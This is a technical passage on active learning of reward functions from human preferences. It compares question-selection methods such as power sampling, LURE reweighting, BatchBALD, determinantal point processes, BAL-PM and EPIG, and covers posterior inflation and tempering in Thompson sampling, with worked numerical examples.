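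These results don't clearly show whether adding noise protects against errors in the posterior. The repeated digits were designed to make redundant batches perform badly, so a method that merely avoids duplicates would do well on them even with a perfect posterior. A system that asks one question at a time recomputes its scores after every answer, so it has no stale scores for the noise to correct. However, most of these experiments used a dropout posterior, which can be badly wrong, and some of the benefit may have come from relying less on its scores. Kirsch and Gal mention that BALD picks better batches when it uses fewer dropout samples, which makes its scores noisier and has much the same effect as adding noise.

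Separating the two explanations would require a run with batches of one. If power sampling still beat plain selection there, redundancy within a batch could not be the reason. The results do suggest that moderate randomness does little harm when the scores are good. On a synthetic version of the treatment-effect task, power sampling performed like random selection at $\kappa = 0.1$, improved until about $\kappa = 5$, and then declined towards the performance of top-K.

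### Reweighting the answers

A system that chooses its questions at random, with known probabilities, can also correct for bias in the selection afterwards. The chosen questions tend to be harder than is typical of the pool, so a model's average error on them overstates its average error on the pool, and training the model to minimise that average optimises the wrong objective.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derive weights that remove this bias. Suppose the system asks $n$ questions from a pool of $N$, without repeats. Let $q_t$ be the probability with which it picked its $t$-th question and $\ell_t$ the model's loss on the answer, for example the negative log-likelihood. Their levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE) is

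$$\hat L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} v_t\, \ell_t, \qquad v_t = 1 + \frac{N-n}{N-t}\left(\frac{1}{(N-t+1)\,q_t} - 1\right).$$

The less likely the system was to pick a question, the more weight that question gets. All the weights are 1 if the system makes every pick uniformly at random or asks the whole pool.

For example, suppose a pool has ten questions, and the model's loss is 1 on the question with the highest score and 0.2 on each of the others, so the pool average is 0.28. The system asks one question, choosing at random from the whole pool 20 per cent of the time and taking the top question otherwise. It therefore picks the top question with probability 0.82 and each other question with probability 0.02. Without weights, the expected estimate of the average loss is 0.86, about three times too high. For a single question the LURE weight is $1/(Nq)$, which is 0.122 for the top question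 and 5 for any other. The weighted estimate is then 0.12 with probability 0.82 and 1.00 with probability 0.18, so its expected value is 0.28, equal to the pool average.

No single estimate in this example is close to 0.28. The standard deviation is 0.34, compared with 0.24 if the system had picked its question uniformly. But the variance depends on how well the probabilities match the losses. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the system picks each question with a probability proportional to its loss, the estimate is exact every time. In this example, the system would have to pick the top question 36 per cent of the time and each of the others 7 per cent.

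A random share is about the worst match for LURE's weights. If 40 questions are asked from a pool of 1,000 with a 20 per cent random share, each random answer gets a weight of nearly 5 and each chosen answer a weight of 0.04 or less. The 8 random answers then carry about 98 per cent of the total weight, so training on the weighted answers is almost the same as discarding the 32 chosen answers. Score-weighted sampling spreads its probabilities more evenly, so the weights are less extreme. But LURE requires every question in the pool to have a non-zero chance of being asked, and PowerBALD gives no chance to questions that score zero, so the estimate leaves out their contribution to the loss.

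#### Bayesian updating needs no weights

An exact posterior takes care of the selection by itself. Written out in full, with the probability of each selection included, it is

$$p(\omega \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\omega) \prod_t q(Q_t \mid \text{past})\, P(y_t \mid Q_t, \omega).$$

The system picks $Q_t$ using only the earlier questions and answers, so the factor $q(Q_t \mid \text{past})$ does not contain $\omega$. It is the same for every candidate reward and cancels in the posterior. MacKay dismissed the worry about selection bias for this reason in 1992. Adding the weights would damage the posterior, because each answer to a random question would count as five independent answers and each answer to a chosen question as a small fraction of one.

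Farquhar and colleagues object that this assumes a well-specified model. If no reward function in the family fits the person, the posterior concentrates on the one that best fits the questions asked, which may not be the one that best fits the whole pool. The weights therefore address an error in the assumed model, but they don't restore a peak that the approximation missed or widen a posterior that is too narrow.

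#### Weights that fail to help

The weights improve training only in some cases. Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data, where the model is plainly wrong, and the weights brought the line close to the one they would have got by labelling the whole pool. When they trained a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, the weights removed the bias from the estimated loss without raising its variance, but the trained network was slightly worse than without them. The weights also made the network slightly worse, or made no difference, with dropout, with balanced classes and with images of clothing.

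They attribute this to overfitting. A flexible network fits its training answers better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Selecting hard questions raises that loss. The two biases partly cancel, and removing only one makes things worse.

Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*. They used a network that treats its depth as uncertain and favours shallow versions when data are scarce, and they confirmed that it overfits less than a dropout network. If overfitting were the full explanation, the weights should have improved this network's test performance. Over nine regression data sets with 40 repetitions each, the weights again removed the bias but had practically no effect on test performance.

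Murray and colleagues suggest that the weights add variance to the trained model, which removes any benefit from the lower bias. They also doubt that the two biases can cancel in the way Farquhar and colleagues describe, since error from variance always adds to error from bias. Both studies used softmax sampling, but Murray and colleagues point out that Farquhar and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 10,000 for the neural network, whereas their own study set it to 10. At 10,000, a question that scores 0.01 lower than another is $e^{100}$ times less likely to be chosen, so the condition that every question has a chance is met only in theory.

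Neither study involved preferences, but reward models for language are large networks trained on few answers, and the weights did worst in that setting. The weights are safer for measuring a model than for training it. When the model is fixed and the test questions are new to it, there is no overfitting for the selection bias to offset, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend the weights for evaluation. Uniformly random questions need no weights, so their answers are also a convenient check on whether the posterior is calibrated.

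## Requiring questions to differ from one another

A system can deliberately vary its questions. This matters most when it has to choose a whole batch before seeing any answers, because the highest-scoring questions are often nearly identical.

The two ways to get variety protect differently against errors in the approximate posterior. BatchBALD computes its joint score from that posterior, so errors in the posterior carry over to the score. Other methods measure how far apart the questions are in a feature space, such as speed and clearance, or a language model's internal representation of a prompt. These distances do not depend on the approximate posterior over the reward.

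### Scoring the batch as a whole

BatchBALD, which Kirsch and colleagues introduced for image classification, extends information gain from one question to a set of $b$ questions:

$$I(\omega; y_1, \dots, y_b \mid Q_1, \dots, Q_b) = H(y_1, \dots, y_b) - \sum_{i=1}^{b} \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[H(y_i \mid Q_i, \omega)\big].$$

The first term is the joint entropy of the answers after averaging over the posterior. The second is a sum over questions because the answers are independent once the reward is known. Top-K selection instead adds up the questions' individual gains, which counts shared information more than once, so the total is never less than the joint gain.

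Suppose the robot does not know whether the person prefers slowness or clearance, or whether they want plates lifted high or low. Questions A and B both test slowness against clearance. In each, the person has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the first option under one preference and a 10 per cent chance under the other. Question C tests lifting height, with chances of 80 and 20 per cent. The individual information gains are 0.53 bits for A, 0.53 for B and 0.28 for C, so top-K selection picks A and B. Their gains add up to 1.06 bits, but their joint gain is only 0.74 because the second answer mostly repeats the first. A and C have a joint gain of 0.81 bits.

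Checking every possible batch would take too long, so BatchBALD builds the batch greedily, each time adding the question that raises the joint gain most. Because the joint gain has diminishing returns, a greedy batch achieves at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63 per cent) of the best possible gain.

The experiments help to separate the effects of redundancy from those of posterior error. On handwritten digits, with a dropout posterior and batches of ten, top-K selection needed a median of 120 labels to reach 90 per cent accuracy and 250 to reach 95 per cent. BatchBALD needed 90 and 200, nearly matching a system that chose one label at a time. All three methods used dropout, so most of top-K selection's disadvantage on this task came from redundancy. On a harder set of letters and digits with 47 classes, BatchBALD beat random choice, but top-K selection did not, even with batches of five. Dropout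 was evidently good enough to choose useful labels there once the batches were less redundant.

Requiring questions to differ doesn't help if every network in an ensemble has learned the slowness explanation. Questions A and B then have no gain, and adding either to a batch leaves the joint score unchanged. BatchBALD also relies on how the answers to different questions depend on each other under the posterior, which single scores don't use. Kirsch and colleagues had to apply the same dropout patterns to every candidate in a batch to capture these dependencies.

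### Spreading questions out in feature space

A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over sets that makes sets of similar items unlikely. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, use one to choose questions for robots. They describe question $i$ by $\psi_i$, the difference between the features of its two options, and define the similarity of two questions as

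$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \psi_i - \psi_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets how close two questions must be to count as similar. With $q_i$ as the information gain of question $i$, the simplest version of the rule forms a matrix with entries $L_{ij} = q_i S_{ij} q_j$ and gives each batch a probability proportional to the determinant of its part of the matrix. For a pair, this determinant is

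$$q_i^2\, q_j^2\, (1 - S_{ij}^2).$$

A pair of questions is more probable when both score well and differ from each other. Raising the scores to a higher power puts more weight on information, and with a power of zero, only the differences between questions matter. Biyik and colleagues look for the most probable batch by adding one question at a time.

For the three questions above, let the similarity be 0.95 between A and B and 0.1 between C and either of them. The pair B and C gives the same values as the pair A and C.

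| Pair | Sum of gains | Joint gain | Determinant with scores | Determinant without scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.008 | 0.10 |
| A and C | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.022 | 0.99 |

Every measure except the sum ranks A and C highest. But if all the networks have learned slowness, the scores of A and B fall to zero, and so does the determinant of every pair. Only the last column stays the same. A determinantal rule multiplies distances that don't depend on the reward posterior by scores that do.

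A shortlist makes the dependence stronger. From a pool of 500,000 questions, Biyik and colleagues first keep the 200 with the highest information gain, or 0.04 per cent. They then try several ways to build a varied batch from those 200:

- Medoid selection groups the questions into as many clusters as the batch has places and takes the most central member of each.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same using only questions on the outer edge of the shortlist.
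- Successive elimination repeatedly finds the two closest questions and drops the one with the lower gain.

None of these can ask a question that a wrong posterior has kept off the shortlist.

An earlier version of the determinantal method does include such questions. In *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019) reserve a share of each batch for a second process that ignores the scores and avoids areas already covered, so its choices resemble random ones but are more spread out. In their example, a classification task with a winding boundary, choosing only the most uncertain points missed part of the boundary. Making a third of the choices random reduced the problem but still wasted labels on nearly identical points, which the determinantal version avoided. A determinantal sample that ignored uncertainty altogether also gave a significantly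 more accurate classifier than uniform sampling.

### A batch of two

In the two-weight example, the exact variances are 4 for speed and 1 for clearance, and the faulty posterior gives speed a variance of 0.5. If the robot must choose two questions at once and may repeat one, there are three possible batches. The table gives their joint gains in bits.

| Batch | Exact posterior | Faulty posterior |
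|---|---|---|
| Speed twice | 0.792 | 0.161 |
| One of each | 0.661 | 0.246 |
| Clearance twice | 0.292 | 0.292 |

In this example, BatchBALD picks the speed question twice with the exact posterior and the clearance question twice with the faulty one, so its actual gain drops from 0.792 to 0.292 bits. Requiring the two questions to differ yields 0.661 bits with either posterior. That is 0.13 bits less than BatchBALD gains when the posterior is right and 0.37 bits more when it is wrong, so the requirement raises the expected gain if the chance of error is above about 26 per cent. Two independent random picks average 0.602 bits, which is less than the requirement yields with either posterior, and they improve on BatchBALD only if the chance of error is above about 38 per cent.

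Requiring the questions to differ loses information here because a repeated question is still informative when answers are noisy. After one answer about speed, the variance of the speed weight is still 2, and a second answer adds 0.292 bits, more than a first answer about clearance. If the speed variance had started between 4/5 and 4/3, the best pair would have been one question about each weight, and the requirement would have lost no information.

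Over a longer series, requiring questions to differ loses almost no information. Twenty questions split evenly between the weights yield 2.63 bits, compared with 2.64 for the best split and 1.29 when a stuck posterior makes every question about clearance. The break-even probability falls below 1 per cent. But this calculation assumes that the pool contains only two kinds of question, both worth asking.

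The determinantal rule protects less reliably because it uses scores. Suppose the pool also contains a second clearance question with the same score as the first, and their similarity is $s$. The speed question is unlike either. Under the faulty posterior, the rule pairs a clearance question with the speed question only if $s$ is above about 0.85. If the posterior variance for speed is 0.004 instead, $s$ must exceed 0.99999. The rule's protection weakens as the error gets worse, as PowerBALD's does.

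The posterior can also enter through the similarity measure. Pinsler, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Batch Active Learning as Sparse Subset Approximation*, look for a small batch that would move the posterior nearly as far as labelling the whole pool. For a linear model with noise variance $\sigma_0^2$ and posterior covariance $\Sigma$, they measure the similarity of two items with features $x_n$ and $x_m$ by

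$$\frac{x_n^\top x_m}{\sigma_0^4}\; x_n^\top \Sigma\, x_m.$$

An item's similarity to itself indicates how much it contributes to the full posterior. In the two-weight example, this self-similarity is 0.25 for speed and 0.06 for clearance with the exact covariance, but only 0.03 for speed with the faulty covariance. The method would therefore still undervalue the speed question, even though it produces varied batches.

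### Batches of questions for robots

Biyik and colleagues tested their methods on five simulated tasks: a robot arm reaching for an object, a car in traffic, a device that tosses a capsule towards baskets, a lunar lander and a swimmer. For each task they drew 100 reward functions at random and simulated people who always chose the better option. Each run used six batches of ten questions, or nine batches for the lander, which has more features. They scored each method by the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights.

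The determinantal method did significantly better than all the others on four of the tasks, and successive elimination did best on the lander task. Overall, successive elimination came second, followed by a direct search for the highest joint gain, boundary medoids, medoids and finally top-K selection.

Searching directly for the highest joint gain came only third. There are about $2 \times 10^{16}$ ways to choose 10 questions from 200, and the search had no more time than the slowest of the other methods, so it probably missed the best batches. It may also have been at a disadvantage because the simulated people never made mistakes, but the learner assumed that they did. Under that assumption, the joint gain is too high for batches with near-copies of the same question, because it includes their value as a check on earlier answers.

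These tasks have linear rewards with a few features, and the learners sampled the posterior by random walk, with a slightly simplified answer model. The sampled posterior was therefore probably close to the exact one. The advantage of varied questions over top-K selection shows that variety removes redundancy, but it is little evidence that variety corrects a bad posterior.

The study also compared the determinantal batches with questions chosen one at a time. The batch methods took 3 to 4 seconds on average to generate a question, and the one-at-a-time method took 36 to 146 seconds. The one-at-a-time learner did poorly on the lander and the tossing task, even though it could use every answer before choosing the next question. It designed each pair of motions from scratch, whereas the batch methods picked from the fixed pool, and its optimiser failed on those two tasks. Biyik and colleagues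 expect that one-at-a-time selection from the same pool would have learned more per question, but say it would have been too slow to run. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much information is lost by batching.

Ten people also answered 150 questions each on the driving and tossing tasks, in batches built by successive elimination. The learned driving looked safe and sensible after about 70 questions, and the tossing looked reasonable after about 100. This experiment didn't compare other selection methods, so it shows only that the approach can work with answers from real people.

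### Adding prompt diversity for language models

The most detailed test on language models is of BAL-PM, a method by Melo and colleagues. They used TL;DR, a data set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. It has about 93,000 training comparisons but only about 14,000 distinct posts, so the same post appears with many different pairs of summaries. They approximated the posterior with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter model, and chose 320 comparisons in each of 75 rounds.

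For a prompt $x$ with replies $y_1$ and $y_2$, BAL-PM picks the question that maximises

$$\hat U(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta\, \hat H(X \cup \{x\}).$$

Here $\hat U$ is the information gain estimated by the ensemble, $X$ is the set of prompts already chosen, and $\hat H$ estimates how spread out the prompts would be after adding $x$ to $X$. The weight on variety, $\beta$, is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the Bradley-Terry model. The frozen model supplies the positions of the prompts, so the second term does not depend on any preference answers.

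A standard way to estimate the spread uses the distance from each chosen prompt to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the chosen prompts. Early on there are few of these, so the estimate can mistake a tight cluster for an empty region and keep choosing from it. BAL-PM therefore finds neighbours among all the prompts, chosen or not. Leaving out constants, the term becomes

$$\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi(n+1),$$

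where $D(x)$ is twice the distance to the $k$-th neighbour, $n$ counts the prompts already chosen within that distance, $\psi$ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm, and $d$ is a nominal dimension. Melo and colleagues set $k$ to 13, $d$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.01. With those settings, the first chosen neighbour lowers a question's total score by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the third by 0.0033. The system updates the counts after every pick but leaves the information gains alone until the batch is complete, which makes a large batch cheap to build.

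BAL-PM needed 33 per cent fewer labels than random selection on TL;DR and 68 per cent fewer on summaries of news articles, a kind of text absent from its training data. Training on its 24,000 labels gave about the same performance as training on the full TL;DR set. Plain BALD did no better than random selection on TL;DR but beat it on the news articles. The results were similar with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, where BAL-PM needed 31 to 33 per cent fewer labels than random selection and BALD needed no fewer.

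Only about 70 per cent of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct, and its first batch sometimes repeated a prompt more than ten times. BAL-PM's batches had no repeats for nearly all of training. BAL-PM also beat PowerBALD and softmax sampling, which add noise to the scores without using the prompts themselves.

Melo and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time:

| Change | Result |
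|---|---|
| Drop the spread term | Many redundant questions, as with BALD |
| Drop the information gain | Worse than the full method |
| Replace information gain with the entropy of the averaged prediction | Much worse |
| Look for neighbours only among chosen prompts | About 25 per cent more labels needed on TL;DR, no difference on news |
| Change $\beta$ by a factor of 10 | Still performs well |
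| Change $\beta$ by a factor of 100 | Noticeably worse |
| Add the spread term to a dropout posterior | Better than dropout alone |

Choosing questions by the entropy of the averaged prediction probably does badly because it favours questions with noisy answers, and people typically agree with one another only 60 to 75 per cent of the time in data of this kind.

Melo and colleagues blame BALD's failure on both biased approximate inference and redundant batches. Their experiments can't separate the two, because every run used batches of 320 and the spread term could have helped with either problem. The results point more towards redundancy. BALD kept pace with random selection although about 30 per cent of its prompts were repeats. If the repeats had added no information, the remaining 70 per cent would have been as useful as a full random set, a reduction close to BAL-PM's 33 per cent. This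 argument is rough, because a new pair of summaries for an old post does add information, and random selection also repeats prompts across batches. But removing the information gain also made BAL-PM worse, so the ensemble's scores must have been somewhat useful.

Running BatchBALD or one-at-a-time selection on the same ensemble would show how much of the failure came from redundancy. Any remaining gap between BALD and BAL-PM would be better evidence that variety protects against a wrong posterior.

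### Simulating the missing answers

*Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (Hu and Mussmann, 2025) instead fills in the unknown answers with guesses. The method picks one item, draws a simulated label for it from the current posterior, updates the model as if the label were real, and picks the next item. It runs ten such simulations in parallel and chooses each item by its average score across them. Once the batch is full, it discards the simulated labels and collects real ones.

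This avoids BatchBALD's main computational difficulty. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and twenty have about a million. BatchBALD can sample the combinations instead of listing them, but with batches of 20 it had not finished its first batch in the time the new method took for a whole run.

Hu and Mussmann tested classification on 11 data sets of images, text and tables, with three labelling budgets. Their model was Bayesian logistic regression on features from pretrained networks, whose posterior is much easier to sample than that of a whole neural network. Counting each stage of each run separately, their method was the best or statistically tied with the best 99.7 per cent of the time among Bayesian methods. BALD with top-K selection managed 33 per cent and BatchBALD 51 per cent, though BatchBALD ran only with batches of ten. Part of the lead comes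 from a different score, which top-K selection used to reach 68 per cent. Against non-Bayesian methods the new one was best or tied 88 per cent of the time. (The significance tests did not correct for the large number of comparisons.)

In a direct comparison, choosing items in batches of 20 mostly matched choosing them one at a time, so a system with a good posterior can ask questions in batches and lose little. But a bad posterior also produces bad simulated answers. If the whole ensemble wrongly favors slowness, nearly every simulated answer will too, and the model that chooses the next question will be even more confident in the same mistake.

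### When distance misleads

A distance between questions is only useful if it reflects differences that matter to the reward. Swapping the two options in a robot question turns $\psi$ into $-\psi$, which the simple formula places far from $\psi$ although the question is the same. The formula also depends on units, so measuring clearance in centimetres instead of metres makes differences in clearance count a hundred times as much.

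*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) describes a method that learns a controller's objective from comparisons of its trajectories. The method scores candidate pairs by the model's uncertainty and by their distance from the pairs already labelled. The choice of distance made a practical difference, because one of the distances tested gave generally poor results when used alone.

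BAL-PM measures variety only between prompts. A new prompt receives the full novelty score even if its two replies are nearly identical, and only a low information-gain term can then keep it from being selected. Melo and colleagues also acknowledge a version of the "noisy TV" problem, named after novelty-seeking learning agents that get stuck watching random static. If nonsensical prompts are scattered across the model's representation instead of forming one cluster, each one counts as new.

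Useless questions do more harm when they differ from one another than when they are alike. In the pool with one speed question, one clearance question and 98 useless ones, suppose first that the 98 are useless because their options are nearly identical. Their feature differences are then all close to zero, so they share one location. A batch of 20 spread evenly over the three locations, with seven questions on each weight, yields 2.23 bits, which is less than the 2.64 bits available with a sound posterior but far more than the 1.29 from a stuck one. Now suppose instead that each of the 98 is about a different feature that the person is known not to care about. All 100 questions are then equally far apart. A batch of 20 different questions has only a one in five chance of including the speed question and yields 0.13 bits on average, far less than with the stuck posterior.

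Hu and Mussmann's results show a similar drawback on real data. One of their comparison methods, CoreSet, ignores uncertainty and tries to give every item in the pool a labelled neighbour in feature space. With a model that was easy to fit, CoreSet was best or tied for best 29 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for random selection.

Variety may still be useful at the start, when the reward model has little data. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested this on Anthropic's HH data, a collection of human choices between chatbot replies, with batches of 50. One method it tested was D-optimal design, which for a linear reward picks the questions that most increase the determinant of the information matrix and so spreads them over many directions. This method did well early but then improved little. Choosing the most uncertain comparisons did worse at first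 but caught up, and a score combining both criteria did best throughout. A poor early posterior would produce this pattern, but so would a correct posterior based on little data.

### Varied questions and typical questions

Selecting questions for variety tends to favor outliers, because an unusual question is far from all the others. This is useful if the system will later need to predict answers to similar questions. A representative set resembles the questions the system will face later, so it contains many from common situations and few from rare ones. But in the classification tests of Bıyık and colleagues, a method that picked only the most representative points performed poorly.

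Filtering out irrelevant questions beforehand sounds like an easy solution, but Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that it isn't a general one. It requires knowing at the outset what is relevant, and a rare item can share features with common ones and so reveal a lot about them. They propose scoring each question by what its answer would reveal about other answers. Their score, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), is

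$$\text{EPIG}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{Q^*}\big[I(y;\, y^* \mid Q, Q^*)\big],$$

where $Q^*$ is a question drawn at random from those the system will face and $y^*$ is its answer. To estimate it, the system uses posterior samples to compare the joint probabilities of the two answers with what they would be if the answers were independent. An outlier whose answer would reveal nothing about any likely future question scores zero, however uncertain the answer and however far away the question.

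They tested this on the simulated task where larger pools had made BALD worse. With 100,000 candidates, BALD did far worse than random selection, but EPIG did not. EPIG had its clearest lead over BALD in another test, where the model had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG kept most of that advantage even when the researchers drew $Q^*$ from the pool without knowing which digits would matter, so typical questions in the pool were apparently a good enough guide.

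In the two-weight example, suppose half the future questions are about speed and half about clearance. With the exact posterior and the same Gaussian shortcut as before, EPIG is 0.104 bits for the speed question and 0.015 bits for the clearance question. If every motion in the robot's eventual job has the same speed, EPIG correctly falls to zero for the speed question, because the speed weight no longer matters, and rises to 0.029 bits for the clearance question.

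But EPIG also relies on the approximate posterior, so knowing which questions will matter does not help if the posterior understates the uncertainty about their answers. With the faulty speed variance of 0.5 and the original mix of future questions, the speed question scores 0.004 bits and the clearance question still scores 0.015, so EPIG wrongly picks the clearance question, as plain selection does.

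## Widening the posterior before choosing

If an approximate posterior is too narrow, one remedy is to widen it before choosing the next question. Bandit researchers have long done this with Thompson sampling, mainly because their proofs required it. Widening makes the random draws more varied, and therefore the choices too. But information-gain selection ranks questions instead of drawing at random, so widening the whole posterior by the same factor may leave the ranking unchanged.

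### Inflation and tempering

Covariance inflation multiplies the posterior covariance by a constant $c > 1$ and keeps the mean. Likelihood tempering raises the likelihood to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$p_\alpha(\omega \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\omega) \prod_t P(y_t \mid Q_t, \omega)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1/4$, four identical answers count as much as one normally would.

Suppose the prior is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma_0$ and each answer is a Gaussian measurement with noise variance $s^2$. Writing $X = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ for the feature differences asked about so far, the precision matrices are

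$$\begin{aligned}
\text{exact:} \quad & \Sigma_0^{-1} + X/s^2 \\
\text{tempered:} \quad & \Sigma_0^{-1} + \alpha X/s^2 \\
\text{inflated by } 1/\alpha\text{:} \quad & \alpha \Sigma_0^{-1} + \alpha X/s^2.
\end{aligned}$$

*Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (Li and Luo, 2026) points out that tempering in this model amounts to assuming a noise variance of $s^2/\alpha$. With a flat prior, the tempered and inflated posteriors are identical. Otherwise they differ because inflation weakens the influence of both the prior and the data, while tempering weakens only that of the data and so pulls the mean towards the prior mean.

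The table shows both for the speed weight, with a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 4, a noise variance of 4 and answers that average 2. Each cell gives the mean, then the variance.

| Answers | Exact | Tempered, $\alpha = 1/4$ | Inflated, $c = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 0, 16 |
| 1 | 1.00, 2.00 | 0.40, 3.20 | 1.00, 8.00 |
| 20 | 1.90, 0.19 | 1.67, 0.67 | 1.90, 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.98, 0.040 | 1.92, 0.154 | 1.98, 0.158 |

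After one answer, the inflated variance is twice the prior variance, so the system chooses its next query as if the answer had made it less certain. Tempering can't raise the variance above the prior variance in a Gaussian model. By 100 answers, the two methods give nearly the same variance.

### Why Thompson sampling needs optimistic draws

In a linear bandit, an option's average reward is a weighted sum of its $d$ features. A draw from the posterior is optimistic if the best option's average reward under the draw is at least as high as the true best option's actual average reward. Optimism helps because a learner that underrates the best option may never try it.

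Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, make this precise. Suppose the learner multiplies the posterior standard deviation by $\iota$, the true weights lie within $\rho$ posterior standard deviations of the estimate, and each draw is optimistic with probability at least $p$. Then regret is at most of order

$$\rho\, \iota\, \sqrt{dT/p},$$

apart from logarithmic factors.

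The radius $\rho$ is about $\sqrt d$, because errors in $d$ directions add up. In the worst case, the whole error lies along the features of the best option, and a draw must offset all of it to be optimistic. But a draw typically moves only one standard deviation in any one direction. The chance that it moves at least $\sqrt d$ standard deviations in the direction needed is about one in 19,000 with 15 features, and less than one in a trillion with 50. If the learner multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt d$, and therefore the variance by $d$, the chance is 16 per cent for any number of features. With $\rho$ and $\iota$ both at $\sqrt d$, the bound becomes $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$.

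No algorithm can guarantee regret below order $d\sqrt T$ in linear problems. *Toward Better Use of Data in Linear Bandits* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) notes that algorithms which always act on the most optimistic plausible reward function achieve this rate, up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary Thompson sampling also achieves it on average if the true weights come from the prior it assumes, so it needs an inflated posterior only for the worst-case guarantee.

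#### Failing without inflation

That worst case can occur with just three options and a wrong prior. In an example by Hamidi and Bayati, the learner assumes that each of $3d$ weights has mean 0 and variance 1, but the true mean is $\mu > 0$. One option, $A'$, has negative loadings on the first $d$ weights and a reward of about $-\mu\sqrt d$. The best option, $A$, has the same negative loadings plus positive ones on the other $2d$ weights, for a reward of about $+\mu\sqrt d$. A null option always has a reward of zero.

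The learner starts with $A'$ a quarter of the time. When it does, the bad result also lowers its estimate of $A$, because the two options share $d$ loadings. The null option then looks best, and choosing it reveals nothing, so the estimates don't change. With $\mu = 1$ and 300 weights, a first reward of $-10$ makes the learner estimate $A$ at $-5$ with a standard deviation of 1.6. It then tries $A$ about once in 1,300 rounds. With 1,200 weights, it tries $A$ about once in 8 billion rounds. If the standard deviation is multiplied by the square root of the number of weights, the learner tries $A$ in more than a third of rounds in both cases.

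The same failure can occur when the data are less noisy than the learner assumes. In another example, the learner assumes a noise variance of 1, but the rewards contain no noise. It sees each option in a pair once and then chooses one of them again, favouring options with high readings. Because it treated the first reading as partly noise, seeing the same reading again raises its estimate. The average bias is 0.054 per pair, but an option that loads negatively on the weights from 10,000 such pairs looks, on average, 5.4 worse than it is, while the learner's draws vary by only 0.9. In simulations without noise, the expected time to escape grew exponentially with the number of weights, as the theory predicts.

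These traps need an option that looks safe and gives no information. For preference queries, that would be a comparison of an option with itself, which information-gain selection never chooses because its score is zero. The danger for a preference learner is scoring a question too low.

### The extra √d

The guarantee for inflated Thompson sampling is worse than the best possible by a factor of $\sqrt d$, or about 23 for a reward head with 512 parameters. Mallick, Prateek Jaiswal and two co-authors trace this factor to the inflation. They replace inflation with tempering, which multiplies the variance by roughly $1/\alpha$ once there is plenty of data. Their upper bound grows exponentially with $d$ if $\alpha$ is fixed, but is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T \log T$ if $\alpha = 1/d$.

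Their matching lower bound uses a problem in which every weight is either $+\mu$ or $-\mu$ and the learner sets each feature anywhere between $-1$ and 1. The best choice gives each feature the sign of its weight, and each wrong sign costs $2\mu$. They set $\mu = c_0\sqrt{d/T}$ for a constant $c_0$, so the weights are small and hard to detect. Even by the last round, the tempered posterior's mean for a weight is only about $c_0\sqrt{\alpha d}$ standard deviations from zero, ignoring smaller terms. A draw therefore gets the sign wrong with probability of at least roughly

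$$\Phi\big(-c_0\sqrt{\alpha d}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function.

With $\alpha = 1/d$ and $c_0 = 1$, that expression is 16 per cent for any $d$. The learner gets a constant share of the $d$ signs wrong in each of $T$ rounds, and each mistake adds about $\sqrt{d/T}$ to the regret, so total regret is at least of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$. Without tempering, the same expression is about one in 19,000 for 15 features, and the bound is very weak. The extra $\sqrt d$ therefore comes from tempering this heavily. Mallick and co-authors leave open whether some other form of posterior sampling could avoid it without further assumptions.

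Thompson sampling doesn't need a widened posterior for some problems. In *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, Abeille (2025) proved a regret bound of order $d\sqrt T \log T$ for ordinary Thompson sampling when the set of options is smooth and strongly convex, like a ball. With such a set, a small change in the drawn weights changes the chosen option only slightly. The result doesn't cover a cube, because it has corners, or a fixed pool of video clips.

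Full inflation also looks excessive in ordinary problems. Hamidi and Bayati simulated a problem with 50 weights and 100 new random options in each round. One learner used no inflation, and another used the theoretical amount, which multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{50}$ plus a further term. A third multiplied it by 5 unless the posterior was much wider in some directions than others, in which case it used the full amount. The third learner's regret was much closer to the uninflated learner's than to the fully inflated learner's.

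All these harms are increases in regret, but a learner with high regret can still collect good data, as the over-wide sampler of Phan and colleagues did.

### Inflation and ordinary confidence intervals

Widening can also make the collected data easier to analyse. Suppose two options are equally good, and Thompson sampling has tried each the same number of times. If one is a standard error ahead by chance, the learner picks it next with probability 84 per cent. The chance error in the estimates then also affects how much data each option gets, so ordinary confidence intervals no longer have the right coverage.

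Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, prove that inflation breaks this loop in a bandit with any fixed number of separate options. If $c$ grows with the number of rounds, however slowly, the options tied for best are eventually tried equally often. A worse option with a gap of $\Delta$ gets about $2c\log(T/c)/\Delta^2$ tries. Because these counts become predictable, the usual interval around the plain average is valid again, without any reweighting. However, inflation makes regret roughly $c$ times as high.

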